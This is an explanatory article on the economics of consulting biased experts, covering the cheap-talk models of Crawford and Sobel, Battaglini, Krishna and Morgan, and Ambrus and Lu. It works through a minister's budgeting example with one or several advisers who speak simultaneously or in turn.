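# Consulting several biased experts with opposing or independent interests

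## What one biased expert will reveal

Consulting biased experts is a problem in game theory and the economics of information. A decision-maker must choose an action after hearing from advisers who know more than she does but whom she has reason to distrust. Voters, judges, company boards and ministers all face this problem. Since the early 1980s, economists have worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from such advice, and when several advisers with different interests will teach her more than one. The single-adviser case is the benchmark for measuring what a second adviser adds.

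A minister has to set a programme's budget. The programme needs between nothing and 120 million, and she considers every amount in that range equally likely. Her adviser knows the exact amount, but he always wants 10 million more than the programme needs, and she knows this. How much of what he knows will he reveal to her?

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the model that economists still use for this question. The minister is the decision maker ("receiver" in many papers), who hears the advice and chooses an action, y. The adviser is the expert (the "sender"), who gives the advice and cares which action she chooses. The state, θ, is what the adviser knows and the minister does not. In the simplest version, θ is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Her loss is (y − θ)², so she wants the action to match the state. His loss is (y − θ − b)², where b is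 his bias, the gap between the action he wants and the action best for her in the same state. If 120 million counts as 1, the adviser's bias is b = 1/12.

His advice here is cheap talk. It costs nothing to give, she cannot verify it, and it binds nobody.

### Why exact honesty fails

Suppose the minister believed every figure the expert gave her. When the programme needs 50 million, he would report 60 million and get the budget he wants. She can foresee this and subtract 10 million from whatever he reports, but then he will report 70 million. Because he knows that she knows the size of his bias, he can anticipate any such correction, so no way of interpreting his reports will lead him to reveal the exact need.

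A cruder code can survive, because it takes away the option of exaggerating by a little. Suppose the adviser can say only "low" or "high", and "high" gets a much larger budget than "low". An adviser whose programme needs rather little would like somewhat more than "low" will bring him, but "high" would bring him far too much even for his own taste. So he tells the truth. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of their game has this form: the expert divides the range of states into intervals and reports, in effect, only which interval the state lies in. They proved it for a broad class of preferences, of which the squared losses are a special case. (One of their proofs had a mistake in it. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, supplied a correct one, and the theorem stands.)

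The intervals cannot be very fine. Take any two neighbouring budgets that the adviser can bring about, and the state t at which he is indifferent between them. With squared losses, his ideal budget there, t + b, lies exactly halfway between the two. The minister chooses the smaller budget when needs are below t, so it is no larger than t. The larger one must then be at least t + 2b. Any two budgets the adviser can bring about are therefore at least 2b apart, and only finitely many fit between 0 and 1.

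All this depends on the adviser being able to misstate the figure slightly. If the programme could only need 0, 30, 60 or 90 million, the smallest possible lie would be 30 million. An adviser who wants 10 million more than the programme needs would then report honestly, because the truth leaves him 10 million short of what he wants, while overstating the need by 30 million would put him 20 million over. In *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) uses a similar grid of states to make the general point that full honesty is possible when the bias is small enough, but not once the grid is fine enough.

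### The calculation for b = 1/12

Call the break between "low" and "high" θ₁. On hearing "low", the minister knows only that the need lies somewhere between 0 and θ₁, and her best budget is the midpoint, θ₁/2. On hearing "high" it is (θ₁ + 1)/2. An adviser who sees a need of exactly θ₁ must be indifferent between the two words, since otherwise advisers on one side of the break would want to cross it. His ideal, θ₁ + b, must therefore lie midway between the two budgets:

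θ₁ + b = ½ [θ₁/2 + (θ₁ + 1)/2] = θ₁/2 + 1/4

which gives θ₁ = 1/2 − 2b. With b = 1/12 the break is at 1/3.

The adviser says "low" when the programme needs less than 40 million and "high" when it needs more, and the minister budgets 20 million for "low" and 80 million for "high". The adviser wants 10 million more than the programme needs. If it needs 36 million, he wants 46 million, which is 26 million from the low budget and 34 million from the high one, so he says "low". If it needs 44 million, he wants 54 million, which is closer to the high budget, so he says "high". An even split at 60 million would fail. The budgets would then be 30 and 90 million, and an adviser who saw a need of 55 million would want 65 million and say "high" when the truth was "low". The cutoff therefore has to be below 60 million, which makes his advice more precise when he reports a small need, the report that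 goes against his bias.

Within an interval of length L, the expected squared error around the midpoint is L²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability L. Her expected loss is therefore (1/12)[(1/3)³ + (2/3)³] = 1/36, or about 0.028. With no advice, she would set the budget at the midpoint of the whole range and her expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083, which equals b only by coincidence. His advice removes two thirds of her expected loss even though she cannot trust him. Her typical error in money, measured as the square root of the expected loss, falls from about 35 million to 20 million.

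The expert can say at most two things here. The same indifference condition, applied at every break, makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. Here 4b is 1/3, so three intervals would have lengths ℓ, ℓ + 1/3 and ℓ + 2/3. These add up to 1 only if ℓ is zero, which leaves only two intervals. The limit depends on the bias.

| Bias b | In the minister's money | Most intervals possible | Breaks | Her expected loss |
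| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/4 | 30 million | 1 (no information) | none | 0.083 |
| 1/6 | 20 million | 2 | 1/6 | 0.049 |
| 1/12 | 10 million | 2 | 1/3 | 0.028 |
| 1/24 | 5 million | 3 | 1/6, 1/2 | 0.014 |

The expert loses by this too. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) point out in *Straight Talk* that in this version of the game the two parties' payoffs differ by b² in every equilibrium. The expert's expected loss is therefore 1/36 + 1/144, about 0.035. If he told the truth and the decision maker believed him, it would be 1/144, about 0.007. He would gladly promise honesty before he learns the need, but she knows he would break the promise once he learned it, so both are worse off.

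The minister and her adviser, with b = 1/12, return in the next two sections, where a second adviser joins the first.

### Equilibrium, and why there are so many

An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which no party gains by changing strategy alone. In this game, the expert's message must be his best choice given how the decision maker will respond, her action must be best given her beliefs, and her beliefs must follow from his strategy by Bayes' rule wherever that rule applies. Full revelation means that she always learns the state. No equilibrium achieves this when there is a single expert, the state is continuous and his bias is not zero.

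Bayes' rule does not always determine what the decision maker should believe. Suppose the expert is supposed to say "low" or "high" but instead says "exactly 51 million". That message has probability zero in equilibrium, so the rule cannot be applied. Her belief after such a message is called an off-path belief, and under the theory she has considerable freedom in choosing it. With one expert, this freedom is fairly harmless, because she can treat the unexpected message as if it meant "high", and he gains nothing by sending it. With two experts, the unexpected message may be a pair of reports that disagree, and what she would believe after receiving them can determine whether either expert has a reason to be honest.

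Cheap talk games have many equilibria. Some differ only trivially, since words mean only what the parties' strategies make them mean, and "low" and "high" could swap places. More importantly, equilibria can differ in their number of intervals. Whenever an equilibrium with several intervals exists, so does one with fewer, down to a single interval. In the single-interval equilibrium, which economists call babbling, the adviser's words have no connection with the need, so the minister rightly ignores them, and because she ignores them he has no reason to make them informative. Valsecchi (2018) points out in *Learning from Experts* that a decision maker who expects worthless advice will get it, whatever the expert knows, but finds this result hard to square with how much people actually use experts.

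Of the possible equilibria, Crawford and Sobel favoured the one with the most intervals, because under some further assumptions both parties prefer it before the expert learns the state. Wolitzky describes a more formal argument by Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel. Consider an adviser whose programme needs nothing. Under babbling the minister gives him 60 million when he wants only 10 million, so he would gladly confess that the programme needs nothing. Such a confession is easy to believe from someone biased upward, so babbling looks fragile. In the two-interval equilibrium he gets 20 million, which is 10 million more than he wants. Confessing would leave him 10 million short, which is no better for him, so the equilibrium holds. The argument is reasonable, but it needs an assumption about which confessions the minister will believe, and the definition of equilibrium does not supply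 one.

### What else the minister could do with one expert

The minister could talk to the adviser for longer. *Cheap Talk*, an encyclopedia entry by Krishna and Morgan (2018), lists longer conversation among the remedies for a biased expert, along with contracts and further experts. Wolitzky works through Krishna and Morgan's example of such a conversation, with a slightly larger bias of 1/10, or 12 million. The adviser first says whether the need is above 24 million. If it is, they run a lottery that neither can rig. With probability 5/9, he may go on to say whether the need is above 48 million. With probability 4/9, the conversation stops and the minister grants 72 million. An adviser who sees a need just under 24 million would therefore risk getting far too much if he exaggerated, and this risk keeps him honest where he would exaggerate in a plain report.

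The scheme reduces her expected loss only slightly, from about 0.031 to 0.030. A more elaborate conversation could not do better, because for biases below 1/8 a scheme of this kind already matches the best that a trusted go-between could achieve by garbling the adviser's messages. Conversation matters more for larger biases. Chen and colleagues note that a single round of advice carries information only for biases up to 1/4, and a second round extends the range to 1/√8, about 0.35.

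Letting the adviser set the budget would help her far more. He would always choose 10 million too much, for a loss of b² = 1/144, or about 0.007, which is a quarter of what she loses by listening to him and deciding herself. Capping his choice at 110 million would reduce the loss slightly further, to about 0.006. But once he has named a figure, she can work out the true need by subtracting 10 million, and she will want to cut the budget. If he expects the cut, he will pad the figure, which brings back the original problem. Delegation works only if she can commit to not taking the decision back, and a good part of the case for a second expert depends on how often decision makers can't make that commitment.

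### Kinds of advice and relations between experts

Commitment is the power to fix in advance what one will reveal, or how one will respond, and be held to it. The adviser who would gladly have promised honesty lacks this power. Whether an expert can commit is one of the main divisions in the subject. *Cheap Talk and Bayesian Persuasion Models* (Jiang, 2024) uses it to separate two families of models. Persuasion, in the technical sense, requires the expert to commit to a rule for what he will disclose, and cheap talk does not.

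The other division is whether experts can prove what they say. Verifiable evidence is information that an expert can withhold but cannot forge, such as audited accounts. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik divides most of the theory of direct communication into models where experts can hide information but not lie and models where they can lie freely. Real advice often falls between these two cases. For example, an expert may lose his reputation by making a false statement, and Valsecchi's survey covers models in which repeated dealings give even a hostile adviser a reason to tell the truth for a while.

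With more than one expert, it also matters how their interests compare. Like-biased experts want to move the decision in the same direction, for example two programme heads who both want a larger budget, one by 10 million and the other by 20 million. Opposed experts, such as a programme head and a treasury official, want to move it in opposite directions. A second expert of either kind may improve on the 0.028 that the minister can reach with one. The size of the improvement depends on whether the two report together or in turn.

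When a decision has more than one part, experts can also be biased along different dimensions. One adviser might inflate the total budget, while another wants more of the money for his own region. Extra dimensions help even with one expert. Chakraborty and Harbaugh study advisers with very strong biases, such as stock analysts who gain by pushing stocks. An expert who wants the highest possible action in every state can reveal nothing about a single quantity, but he may still be able to make an honest comparison. Wolitzky presents their example of a seller with two goods and a customer who will buy at most one. The seller will always praise either good if asked about its quality, but he has no reason to lie about which is better, since he earns the same from both. If the values of the goods and the customer's alternative are all spread evenly between 0 and 1, his answer raises the chance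 of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves the customer better off.

The experts in all these models may be people, firms, lobbies or AI systems, because the models describe each expert only by what it knows, wants and can say.

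## Comparing reports given at the same time

Suppose the minister asks two programme heads what the programme needs. Both know the exact amount, but one wants 10 million more than that and the other wants 20 million more. She hears them separately, so neither knows what the other said, and she acts on the lower figure.

If the programme needs 50 million and the second head says so, the first head can't raise the budget by reporting 60 million or 100 million. He can only lower it by reporting less than 50 million, and he wants a budget above 50 million. The same is true of the second head when the first tells the truth. Neither gains by lying alone, so the minister can learn exactly how much the programme needs, however large the two biases are. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 1999) describes this equilibrium and credits it to Krishna and Morgan.

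The minister also has to be willing to follow the rule. When the reports are 100 million and 50 million, she must believe the lower one, which is easy to defend here because a head who wants a bigger budget has no reason to understate the need. But the incentive to be honest is weak. A head who pads his figure while the other is honest loses nothing, and if both pad by 10 million, both are better off. The rule also fails if one head hears the other's figure before giving his own.

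### Experts who pull in opposite directions

Suppose a treasury official, who wants 10 million less than the programme needs, replaces the second head. The official can push the budget down by understating the need if the minister acts on the lower report, and the programme head can push it up if she acts on the higher one. So she needs another way to respond when the reports disagree.

Political scientists encountered this problem when studying how the US Congress uses its committees. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1989), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules with a Heterogeneous Committee*, modelled a legislature that hears two committee members with opposed views. They found an equilibrium in which the legislature learns only part of what the members know, but they did not prove that it could never learn everything. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative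 Rules*, showed that full efficiency is possible when the legislature can choose any policy (the open rule). They also found that some inefficiency always remains when it must choose between a member's proposal and the status quo (the closed rule). Battaglini's 1999 paper gives the exact condition under which two opposed experts can reveal everything.

His condition is easiest to derive on the range from 0 to 1. Let h be the size of the programme head's upward bias and k the size of the official's downward bias. The head reports p and the official reports t. In the proposed equilibrium both tell the truth, so if p and t differ, one of them has lied, but the minister cannot tell which. She needs a single action, y, that would leave the liar no better off than if he had told the truth, whichever of the two he is.

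- If the head lied, the true state is t. Honesty would have brought him t, and he wants t + h. He gains only if y lies strictly between t and t + 2h.
- If the official lied, the true state is p. Honesty would have brought him p, and he wants p − k. He gains only if y lies strictly between p − 2k and p.

So y has to stay out of both intervals.

Suppose first that the head's figure is the lower one, p < t. Then any y from p to t works. The head wants a higher action and the official wants a lower one, so whichever of them lied has moved the action in the direction he didn't want.

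The harder case is p > t, where each expert has erred in the direction he favours. Try y = 0. It is never above t, so it never rewards the head. It also deters the official as long as p − 2k is at least 0, that is, p ≥ 2k. Now try y = 1. It is never below p, so it never rewards the official, and it deters the head as long as t + 2h is at most 1, that is, t ≤ 1 − 2h. Both extremes fail only if p < 2k and t > 1 − 2h. Since t < p, this would mean

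1 − 2h < t < p < 2k

and therefore h + k > 1/2. If the two biases sum in size to at most 1/2, one of the extremes always works, and full revelation is possible.

If h and k sum to more than 1/2, some pairs of reports do fall in that gap, and no action deters both the head and the official. To deter the head, y must be at most t, because t + 2h is above 1. Any such y is below p, so deterring the official would require y to be at most p − 2k. That is below 0, where no action is available.

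Battaglini states the result for a range from −W to W, where full revelation is possible if and only if the biases sum to at most W. He also shows that every fully revealing equilibrium in which the experts report in code has an equivalent with truthful reports, so using a different code cannot make full revelation possible when the biases sum to more than W.

The range of possible needs matters because the minister has not committed in advance to how she will respond to a disagreement. Her response must therefore be her best choice given some belief about the need. She can set a budget of zero if she believes the programme needs nothing, but no belief would justify 200 million for a programme that never needs more than 120 million. A wider range gives her more unwelcome budgets to choose from.

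### The minister's two advisers

With biases of +1/12 and −1/12, the sizes sum to 1/6, well within the limit. For the minister, 2k is 20 million. If the head reports more than the official, the minister can therefore set the budget at 120 million when the head's figure is below 20 million, and at zero otherwise.

Suppose the head reports 70 million, the official reports 50 million, and she sets the budget at zero. If the need is really 50 million, the head wanted 60 million and would have done much better by agreeing with the official. If it is really 70 million, the official also wanted 60 million and would have done much better by agreeing with the head. A zero budget doesn't work when the reports are 15 million and 10 million. If the need were 15 million, the official would want 5 million, which is closer to zero than to 15 million, so the official would gain by reporting 10 million. A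 budget of 120 million deters them both.

Both advisers tell the truth, the minister never has to carry out either threat, and her expected loss is zero, compared with 0.028 with one adviser. The gain is larger when the biases are 30 million in each direction, or 1/4 each. A single adviser with that bias can tell her nothing, but two with opposite biases just satisfy the condition, so they can fully inform her.

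The scheme fails when the biases are 40 million in each direction. If the head reports 61 million and the official reports 60 million, either could be misreporting. If the need is 61 million, the official wants 21 million, so he would misreport even to get a budget of zero. If the need is 60 million, the head wants 100 million and would misreport even to get a budget of 120 million. Every budget between zero and 120 million also rewards one of them for misreporting.

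Even where the scheme works, the minister has to respond drastically to a small disagreement. Suppose again that the biases are 10 million, and that the reports are 51 million and 50 million. Any budget strictly between 31 million and 70 million would reward one of the possible liars, so the minister has to set the budget at 31 million or less, or at 70 million or more.

### What errors do to the scheme

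To justify that cut, the minister must believe that the programme needs no more than 31 million, even though one well-informed expert has told her it needs 50 million and another has told her 51 million. The definition of equilibrium allows this off-path belief because two honest experts who both know the state never disagree. Battaglini constructed these equilibria but did not claim that any of them is plausible.

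His test is to let the experts make mistakes. Each sees the true state with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε he sees an unrelated random value instead, and he cannot tell that this has happened. Disagreements now occur even when both are honest, so the minister can no longer believe whatever she likes after one. If a mistaken reading is as likely to fall anywhere in the range as the need itself, her best estimate after reports p and t is

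[(1 − ε)(p + t) + ε/2] / (2 − ε)

For small ε this is almost exactly halfway between the two reports, since either expert is equally likely to have made the mistake.

An adviser can exploit a minister who splits the difference. If the programme needs 50 million, the head is nearly sure that the official will say 50 million. The head therefore says 70 million, and the minister settles on 60 million, which is exactly the budget he wanted. The official can likewise push the budget down by saying 30 million. If both do this, the budget is again 50 million, and each has a reason to exaggerate further.

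The rule of acting on the lower report fails for the same reason. When two like-biased experts are honest but fallible, the lower figure is no more likely to be right than the higher one, so she has no reason to act on it. Battaglini proves that in one dimension no equilibrium with truthful reports and full revelation survives these errors, however small ε is and whatever the biases. If both biases are large enough, no fully revealing equilibrium survives in any code. (His main theorem concerns decisions with two dimensions, where the problem disappears.)

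### Asking each expert for half of the answer

The objection rules out exact revelation, but a decision maker may be satisfied with learning the state approximately. *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders* (Ambrus and Lu, 2013) shows that she can do so if the range of states is large relative to the experts' biases. Each expert reports half of a code rather than the state itself, and every possible pair of halves identifies a small interval of states.

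A larger programme might need anything up to 1,000 million, with advisers still biased by 10 million in each direction. The range divides into 20 blocks of 50 million, and each block into 20 cells of 2.5 million. The head reports the position of the right cell within its block, a number from 1 to 20. The official's number equals that position in the first block, is one higher in the second, two higher in the third, and so on, starting again at 1 after 20. Together the two numbers identify one of the 400 cells. The minister sets the budget at the middle of that cell, which is never more than 1.25 million from the amount needed.

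The shifting list keeps cells that share a number far apart. Two cells with the same number from the head are at least one block, or 50 million, apart. Two cells with the same number from the official are at least 19 cells, or 47.5 million, apart. So if the head gives a false number while the official is honest, he moves the budget by at least 47.5 million, far more than the 10 million or so he wanted. He therefore does better to be honest, and so does the official, for the same reason.

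The experts' two numbers can never contradict each other here, so the minister needs no special beliefs to punish a lie. A lie would send the budget to a distant cell, so each expert strictly prefers to tell the truth. A small enough chance of Battaglini's random errors therefore does not change his choice. Ambrus and Lu prove that as the range grows and the errors become rarer, outcomes can come arbitrarily close to full revelation.

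With this layout and equal biases, the scheme requires a range at least 16 times the bias. For a bias of 10 million that is 160 million, so the minister's original programme of 120 million is too small. Someone also has to propose the numbering and get both experts to follow it, because the numbers correspond to nothing in the subject they are advising on. Ambrus and Lu therefore recommend the scheme more as something a decision maker might design than as a description of how people already give advice.

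The scheme is also sensitive to the kind of error in the experts' readings. If every reading is slightly off, an expert who sees a value near the edge of a cell cannot tell which side his colleague's reading fell on, and a mismatch would send the budget to another block. He may then shade his own number to avoid the worse mismatch. His colleague will adjust to that, and experts can end up misreporting even when their readings are well away from the edge. Ambrus and Lu leave open how much one round of direct reports can convey under errors of this type. They propose an impartial mediator who passes on compatible reports and answers incompatible ones with a random message so extreme that the expected loss from any lie is infinite. That proof requires a state that can take unboundedly large values, and budgets are bounded.

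### What the minister can count on

In *Monotonic Cheap Talk*, Lu (2018) asks what experts can convey if the decision maker's action always rises when any one expert sends a higher message. He justifies this requirement by supposing that she may misunderstand a message. When she hears an unexpected combination of messages, she does not know which one she misunderstood, so she chooses an action in between. Equilibria of this type divide the range of possible states into intervals, as Crawford and Sobel's do with one expert, and a single expert is responsible for each boundary between intervals. Lu adds that his earlier work reached the same interval structure by requiring robustness to a broader class of errors than Battaglini's.

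For the minister and her two opposed advisers, the best equilibrium of this kind has three intervals. The programme head says whether the need is below about 27 million, and the official says whether it is above about 93 million. The minister budgets about 13 million if the head says "low", 107 million if the official says "high", and 60 million if neither does. If the head says "low" and the official says "high", which should never happen, she also budgets 60 million.

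The breaks come from the same indifference condition as before. At a break that the head controls, the next interval is longer than the last by 4 × 1/12, or 1/3. At a break that the official controls, it is shorter by 1/3. The three lengths are therefore 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9, and her expected loss is

(1/12)[(2/9)³ + (5/9)³ + (2/9)³] ≈ 0.016

Each expert is most useful when his report goes against his bias, as with a single adviser. Lu finds this pattern in all the equilibria he studies when the experts can be ranked by bias.

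| What the minister does | Expected loss | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hears one adviser | 0.028 | 20 million |
| Hears two opposed advisers, three intervals | 0.016 | 15 million |
| Lets one adviser set the budget | 0.007 | 10 million |
| Hears two opposed advisers, full revelation | 0 | 0 |

In the more robust equilibrium, a second adviser helps the decision maker considerably. But if she can irrevocably delegate the decision, she would do better to delegate than to consult both advisers and decide herself. Consulting both is better only if they reveal all or nearly all of their information. Ambrus and Lu conclude that, when the range of possible states is large, their scheme makes consulting two experts better than delegating to either.

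A second programme head would add nothing in Lu's equilibria. With squared losses and a uniform state, the decision maker needs only the least biased expert on each side. Gick (2008), in *Cheap Talk Equilibria*, argues that a second expert biased in the same direction can still be worth hearing, even when experts make errors. In his example, with biases of 1/20 and 1/15, the second expert adds a yes-or-no signal to the first one's report, and Gick calculates that the loss falls from 0.00637 to 0.00575. The example fails because the one-expert loss at a bias of 1/20 is about 0.016, well over twice his figure, and because his decision maker does not draw the inference she should when the second expert stays silent. The claim may still be true in some other form.

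### A third expert

With three experts who all report the exact state, the minister can act on any figure that at least two of them name. If one expert lies, the other two still agree, so the minister's action doesn't change. As Lu notes, a decision maker can identify a single deviator with three or more reports, but not with two. She no longer needs an action that deters two suspects at once, so the limit of 1/2 no longer applies, and full revelation is an equilibrium for any biases.

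The majority rule also works better under Battaglini's errors. If one of three experts sees a random value, the other two reports still match, and two mistaken experts would almost never report the same wrong value. Lu credits Rubanov (2015) with showing that results close to full revelation can survive such errors as the number of experts grows. But if every expert's reading is slightly off, no two reports match exactly, and the decision maker has no majority to follow. The rule also makes her ignore any single dissenter, which violates Lu's requirement. Under that requirement, with squared losses and a uniform state, adding a third expert helps only if he is less biased than the existing expert who is biased in the same direction.

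### Laboratory tests

Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, tested Gilligan and Krehbiel's model with human subjects. Two committee members gave information to a legislature, which then decided under either the open or the closed rule. The members' information improved the legislature's decisions despite their bias.

The experiment also supported what political scientists call the outlier principle, that more extreme experts convey less information. This fits poorly with the fully revealing equilibrium, in which the size of the biases should make no difference until their sum passes the limit. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's partly revealing equilibrium, and in Lu's, larger biases reduce the information the decision maker gets. Participants seem to have learned something useful from two biased experts, but not the exact truth.

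Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, Preference Uncertainty, and Jamming*, studied competing senders whose biases were uncertain and found that the senders exaggerated. Their experiment does not directly test the 1/2 condition, because a decision maker who does not know the biases cannot work out which action would deter a liar. But a minister who splits the difference between her advisers gives each a reason to exaggerate, and to exaggerate more once the other does.

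## Experts who speak in turn and rebut each other

In most meetings, the second adviser has heard the first and can either expose a false figure or go along with it. Krishna and Morgan (1999) built the standard model of this in *A Model of Expertise*. One expert speaks, the other speaks after hearing him, and the decision maker then chooses. Both experts know the state exactly, everyone knows both biases, and the decision maker can ignore what she hears. The examples below keep the squared losses and the minister's range of 0 to 120 million.

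### Why one speech each is not enough

Krishna and Morgan prove that no perfect Bayesian equilibrium of this game reveals every state, whatever the two experts' biases. Such an equilibrium requires the second expert to act in his own interest even after the first makes a statement he would never make in equilibrium, so the second will punish a lie only if doing so benefits him.

Suppose two programme heads want 10 million and 20 million more than the programme needs, and the minister could learn the exact need from them. The need is 50 million, but the first head talks as if it were 52 million. The second head wants 70 million. If some reply could get him a budget close to that, he would also use it when the need really was 52 million, because he would then prefer any budget between 52 and 92 million to the correct one. The minister would then fail to learn the exact need, so no such reply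 can exist. The second head's best course is to confirm the 52 million. The first head therefore gains by lying, and the minister cannot count on learning the exact need.

Suppose the treasury official, who wants 10 million less than the programme needs, speaks first, and the head, who wants 10 million more, speaks second. The head has reason to contradict an understated figure, which keeps the official truthful over most of the range, but not near the top. For example, the need might be 110 million and the official might say 105 million. If the need really were 105 million, the head would prefer any budget between 105 and 125 million to one of 105 million, so the minister cannot let him raise the budget to anything in that interval. She would never go above 120 million, so the head cannot raise the budget at all, and it stays at 105 million. If the head speaks first, the same problem arises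 near zero.

### A second expert with the same leaning

When both experts lean the same way, Krishna and Morgan find that the decision maker gains nothing by also consulting the more biased one. In their example, the experts have biases of 1/40 and 1/9, or 3 million and about 13 million in the minister's money, and the less biased expert speaks first.

If she hears only him, the best equilibrium has four intervals, of lengths 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and her expected loss is 0.0083. Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium with both experts also has four intervals, but the breaks are at 1/180, 22/180 and 61/180, so the last interval covers almost two thirds of the range. Her expected loss is about 0.025, three times as large, and her typical error rises from 11 million to 19 million.

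The first expert is indifferent between the neighbouring actions at the 22/180 break, and the second expert is indifferent at the 61/180 break. The lowest break, at 1/180, depends on the second expert's reply. Just above it, the first expert would prefer the lowest action to the one he is supposed to recommend. But if he recommended the lowest action, the second expert would reply with a message that leads to the third action, which is far too high for the first. This threat disciplines the first expert but adds very little information. The drawback is the break at 61/180, because the second expert is so eager for a high action that he cannot credibly separate a state of 0.4 from a state of 0.9.

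Other equilibria that use both experts are less damaging. In one, the first expert says whether the state is above 0.45, and if it is not, the second may add that it is practically zero, which gives a loss of about 0.021. But none can bring the loss below 0.0083, because of what the experts must prefer at a break, a state at which the action jumps up. If the less biased expert strictly preferred the higher action there, the more biased one would too. Just below the break, the first speaker could then talk as if the state were just above it, and the second would not want to bring the action all the way back down. So the less biased expert must be indifferent at the break or prefer the lower action. With squared losses, this means that each interval is longer than the one below it by at least four times the smaller bias. The difference is exactly four times that bias when the less biased expert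 advises alone, so a second expert can only make the intervals grow faster.

The minister with two programme heads should therefore listen only to the one who wants 10 million extra. Even the other head would agree if she asked him before he learned how much funding was needed. His expected loss differs from hers only by a fixed amount, so anything that makes her worse informed raises both losses equally.

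The harm arises because each expert knows that the decision maker is consulting the other. Krishna and Morgan point out that she would surely benefit from a second expert if neither knew about the other. The head who wants 10 million extra would then tell her whether the need is above 40 million, and the head who wants 20 million extra would tell her whether it is above 20 million. Together these answers would reduce her loss from 0.028 to about 0.025.

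Krishna and Morgan restrict the theorem's comparison to monotonic equilibria, in which a higher state never leads to a lower action, and deal with non-monotonic equilibria separately. The restriction matters little in practice, because it would be odd for a greater need to sometimes bring a ministry a smaller budget.

### Opposed experts and the self-serving test

When the official and the head are each biased by 10 million, a second opinion helps the minister. The three-interval equilibrium from the previous section, which reduces her loss from 0.028 to 0.016, also works when the two speak in turn. She can do much better by asking a simple question about the second speaker's advice.

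Krishna and Morgan call the second expert's advice self-serving if he would gain from its adoption, assuming the first expert told the truth. The decision maker ignores self-serving advice and follows the first expert; otherwise, she follows the second. The minister's case illustrates the logic, which Miura (2012) explains step by step in *Strategic Communication Games*.

The need is 50 million, and the official says so. The head would like 60 million. If the need is 50 million, he prefers any budget between 50 and 70 million to the correct one, so the minister disregards any figure he gives in that range. She would believe him if he said 70 million or more, but 70 million is as far from the 60 million he wants as 50 million is. He gains nothing by disagreeing, so he confirms the official's figure.

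Suppose instead that the official says 45 million. The head can now claim 65 million. If the need were 45 million, he would want 55 million, and 65 million would be no better for him than 45 million, so the claim passes the test. It brings him within 5 million of what he actually wants. The official, who hoped for 40 million, gets 65 million instead of the 50 million he would have got by being honest. Overstating the need doesn't help the official either, because the head will agree to a higher figure.

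The head's correction has to be at least 2b above the official's figure, so the scheme needs room above that figure. On the range from 0 to 1, there is enough room in every state below 1 − 2b. In higher states, the minister learns only that the need is between 1 − 2b and 1, and she chooses the midpoint. With b = 1/12, she learns every need below 100 million exactly and budgets 110 million for anything higher. The top interval has length 1/6, so the remaining loss is (1/12)(1/6)³ = 1/2592, or about 0.0004. Her typical error is a little over 2 million, compared with 20 million when she hears only one adviser. If the range had no upper limit, there would always be room for a correction, and, as Miura notes, one speech each would then be enough for full revelation.

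This equilibrium requires less far-fetched reasoning from the minister than the one with simultaneous reports, where she might have to cut the budget to zero because two figures differed by a million. Here she always adopts a figure that one of the experts has recommended, and she bases her choice on what each of them would have wanted to say.

She does need to know the head's bias, but a small mistake about it does little damage. If she thinks the bias is 11 million, she disregards a slightly wider interval, and the official can understate the need by 1 million before the head finds it worthwhile to object. If she thinks it is 9 million, the official has to overstate the need by 1 million to stop the head from jumping to a much higher figure. If both advisers know what she believes, her error about the need is about as large as her error about the bias.

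Errors in what the experts know are more serious. Glynia (2022), in *Essays on Information Economics*, finds that full revelation is still possible if only the second expert's information is imperfect. If both experts see the state with some noise, it is impossible, because the decision maker can no longer work out exactly what the second expert would have wanted. Glynia therefore widens the interval of advice that the decision maker disregards, so that it covers every belief the second expert might hold. The decision maker can then still recover exactly what the first expert saw. This requires opposed biases and a noise structure that everyone knows, on a range that is large but limited. By Glynia's account, the result is as informative as Ambrus and Lu's scheme of split codes, and the experts can give ordinary direct advice. However, the decision maker must know the experts' preferences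 more accurately than in Ambrus and Lu's scheme.

### What a rebuttal adds

The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that opposed experts may reveal everything in an extended debate with a rebuttal. The self-serving test fails at one end of the range, and which end depends on who speaks last. The minister learns every need below 100 million if the head speaks last, and every need above 20 million if the official does. Three speeches (head, official, head) contain both orders, so she can use whichever one suits the need.

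The head first chooses between the two. If the need is 60 million or more, he names the figure, the official may challenge it, and anything said after that is ignored. If the need is below 60 million, the head says only "low", the official names the figure, and the head may rebut it. The self-serving test applies to the last speaker whose statement counts.

With a need of 110 million, the official could cheat when each expert spoke only once. Now the head must name the figure. If he inflates it to 115 million, the official can answer with 95 million. The minister believes this, because an official who knew that the need was 115 million would want 105 million and would gain nothing by getting 95 million instead of 115 million. The head ends up 15 million below the true need. With a need of 10 million, the head says "low" and the official must name the figure. If the official says 5 million,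 the head's rebuttal raises the budget to 25 million.

The head could also choose the wrong order. If he says "low" when the need is 110 million, the official can name a figure just above 100 million, too high for any believable rebuttal, and get almost exactly what he wants. If the head names 60 million when the need is 10 million, the official replies that the programme needs nothing, and the minister believes him because zero is too far below 60 million to be self-serving. Either way the head loses, so he chooses the right order, and the minister learns every need exactly.

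The dividing line can be somewhere other than 60 million, as long as it leaves enough room on each side for corrections. Let h and k be the sizes of the head's and the official's biases, as fractions of the range. The line must be at least 2k, so that the official can correct the head downward, and at most 1 − 2h, so that the head can correct the official upward. Such a line exists if h + k is at most 1/2, which is the limit Battaglini found for simultaneous reports. Within that limit, the rebuttal therefore recovers everything the minister lost by letting the second adviser hear the first.

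A rebuttal round does not guarantee this outcome, because babbling remains an equilibrium no matter how many speeches she allows. The debate reveals the need only if all three understand which speech counts after each opening.

### Extremists, and who should have the last word

Two opposed advisers can be useful together even if each is useless alone. If the official and the head have opposing biases of 40 million each (b = 1/3), either one alone reveals nothing, and simultaneous reports cannot achieve full revelation. But if the head speaks second, the minister learns every need below 40 million exactly, because 1 − 2b is 1/3.

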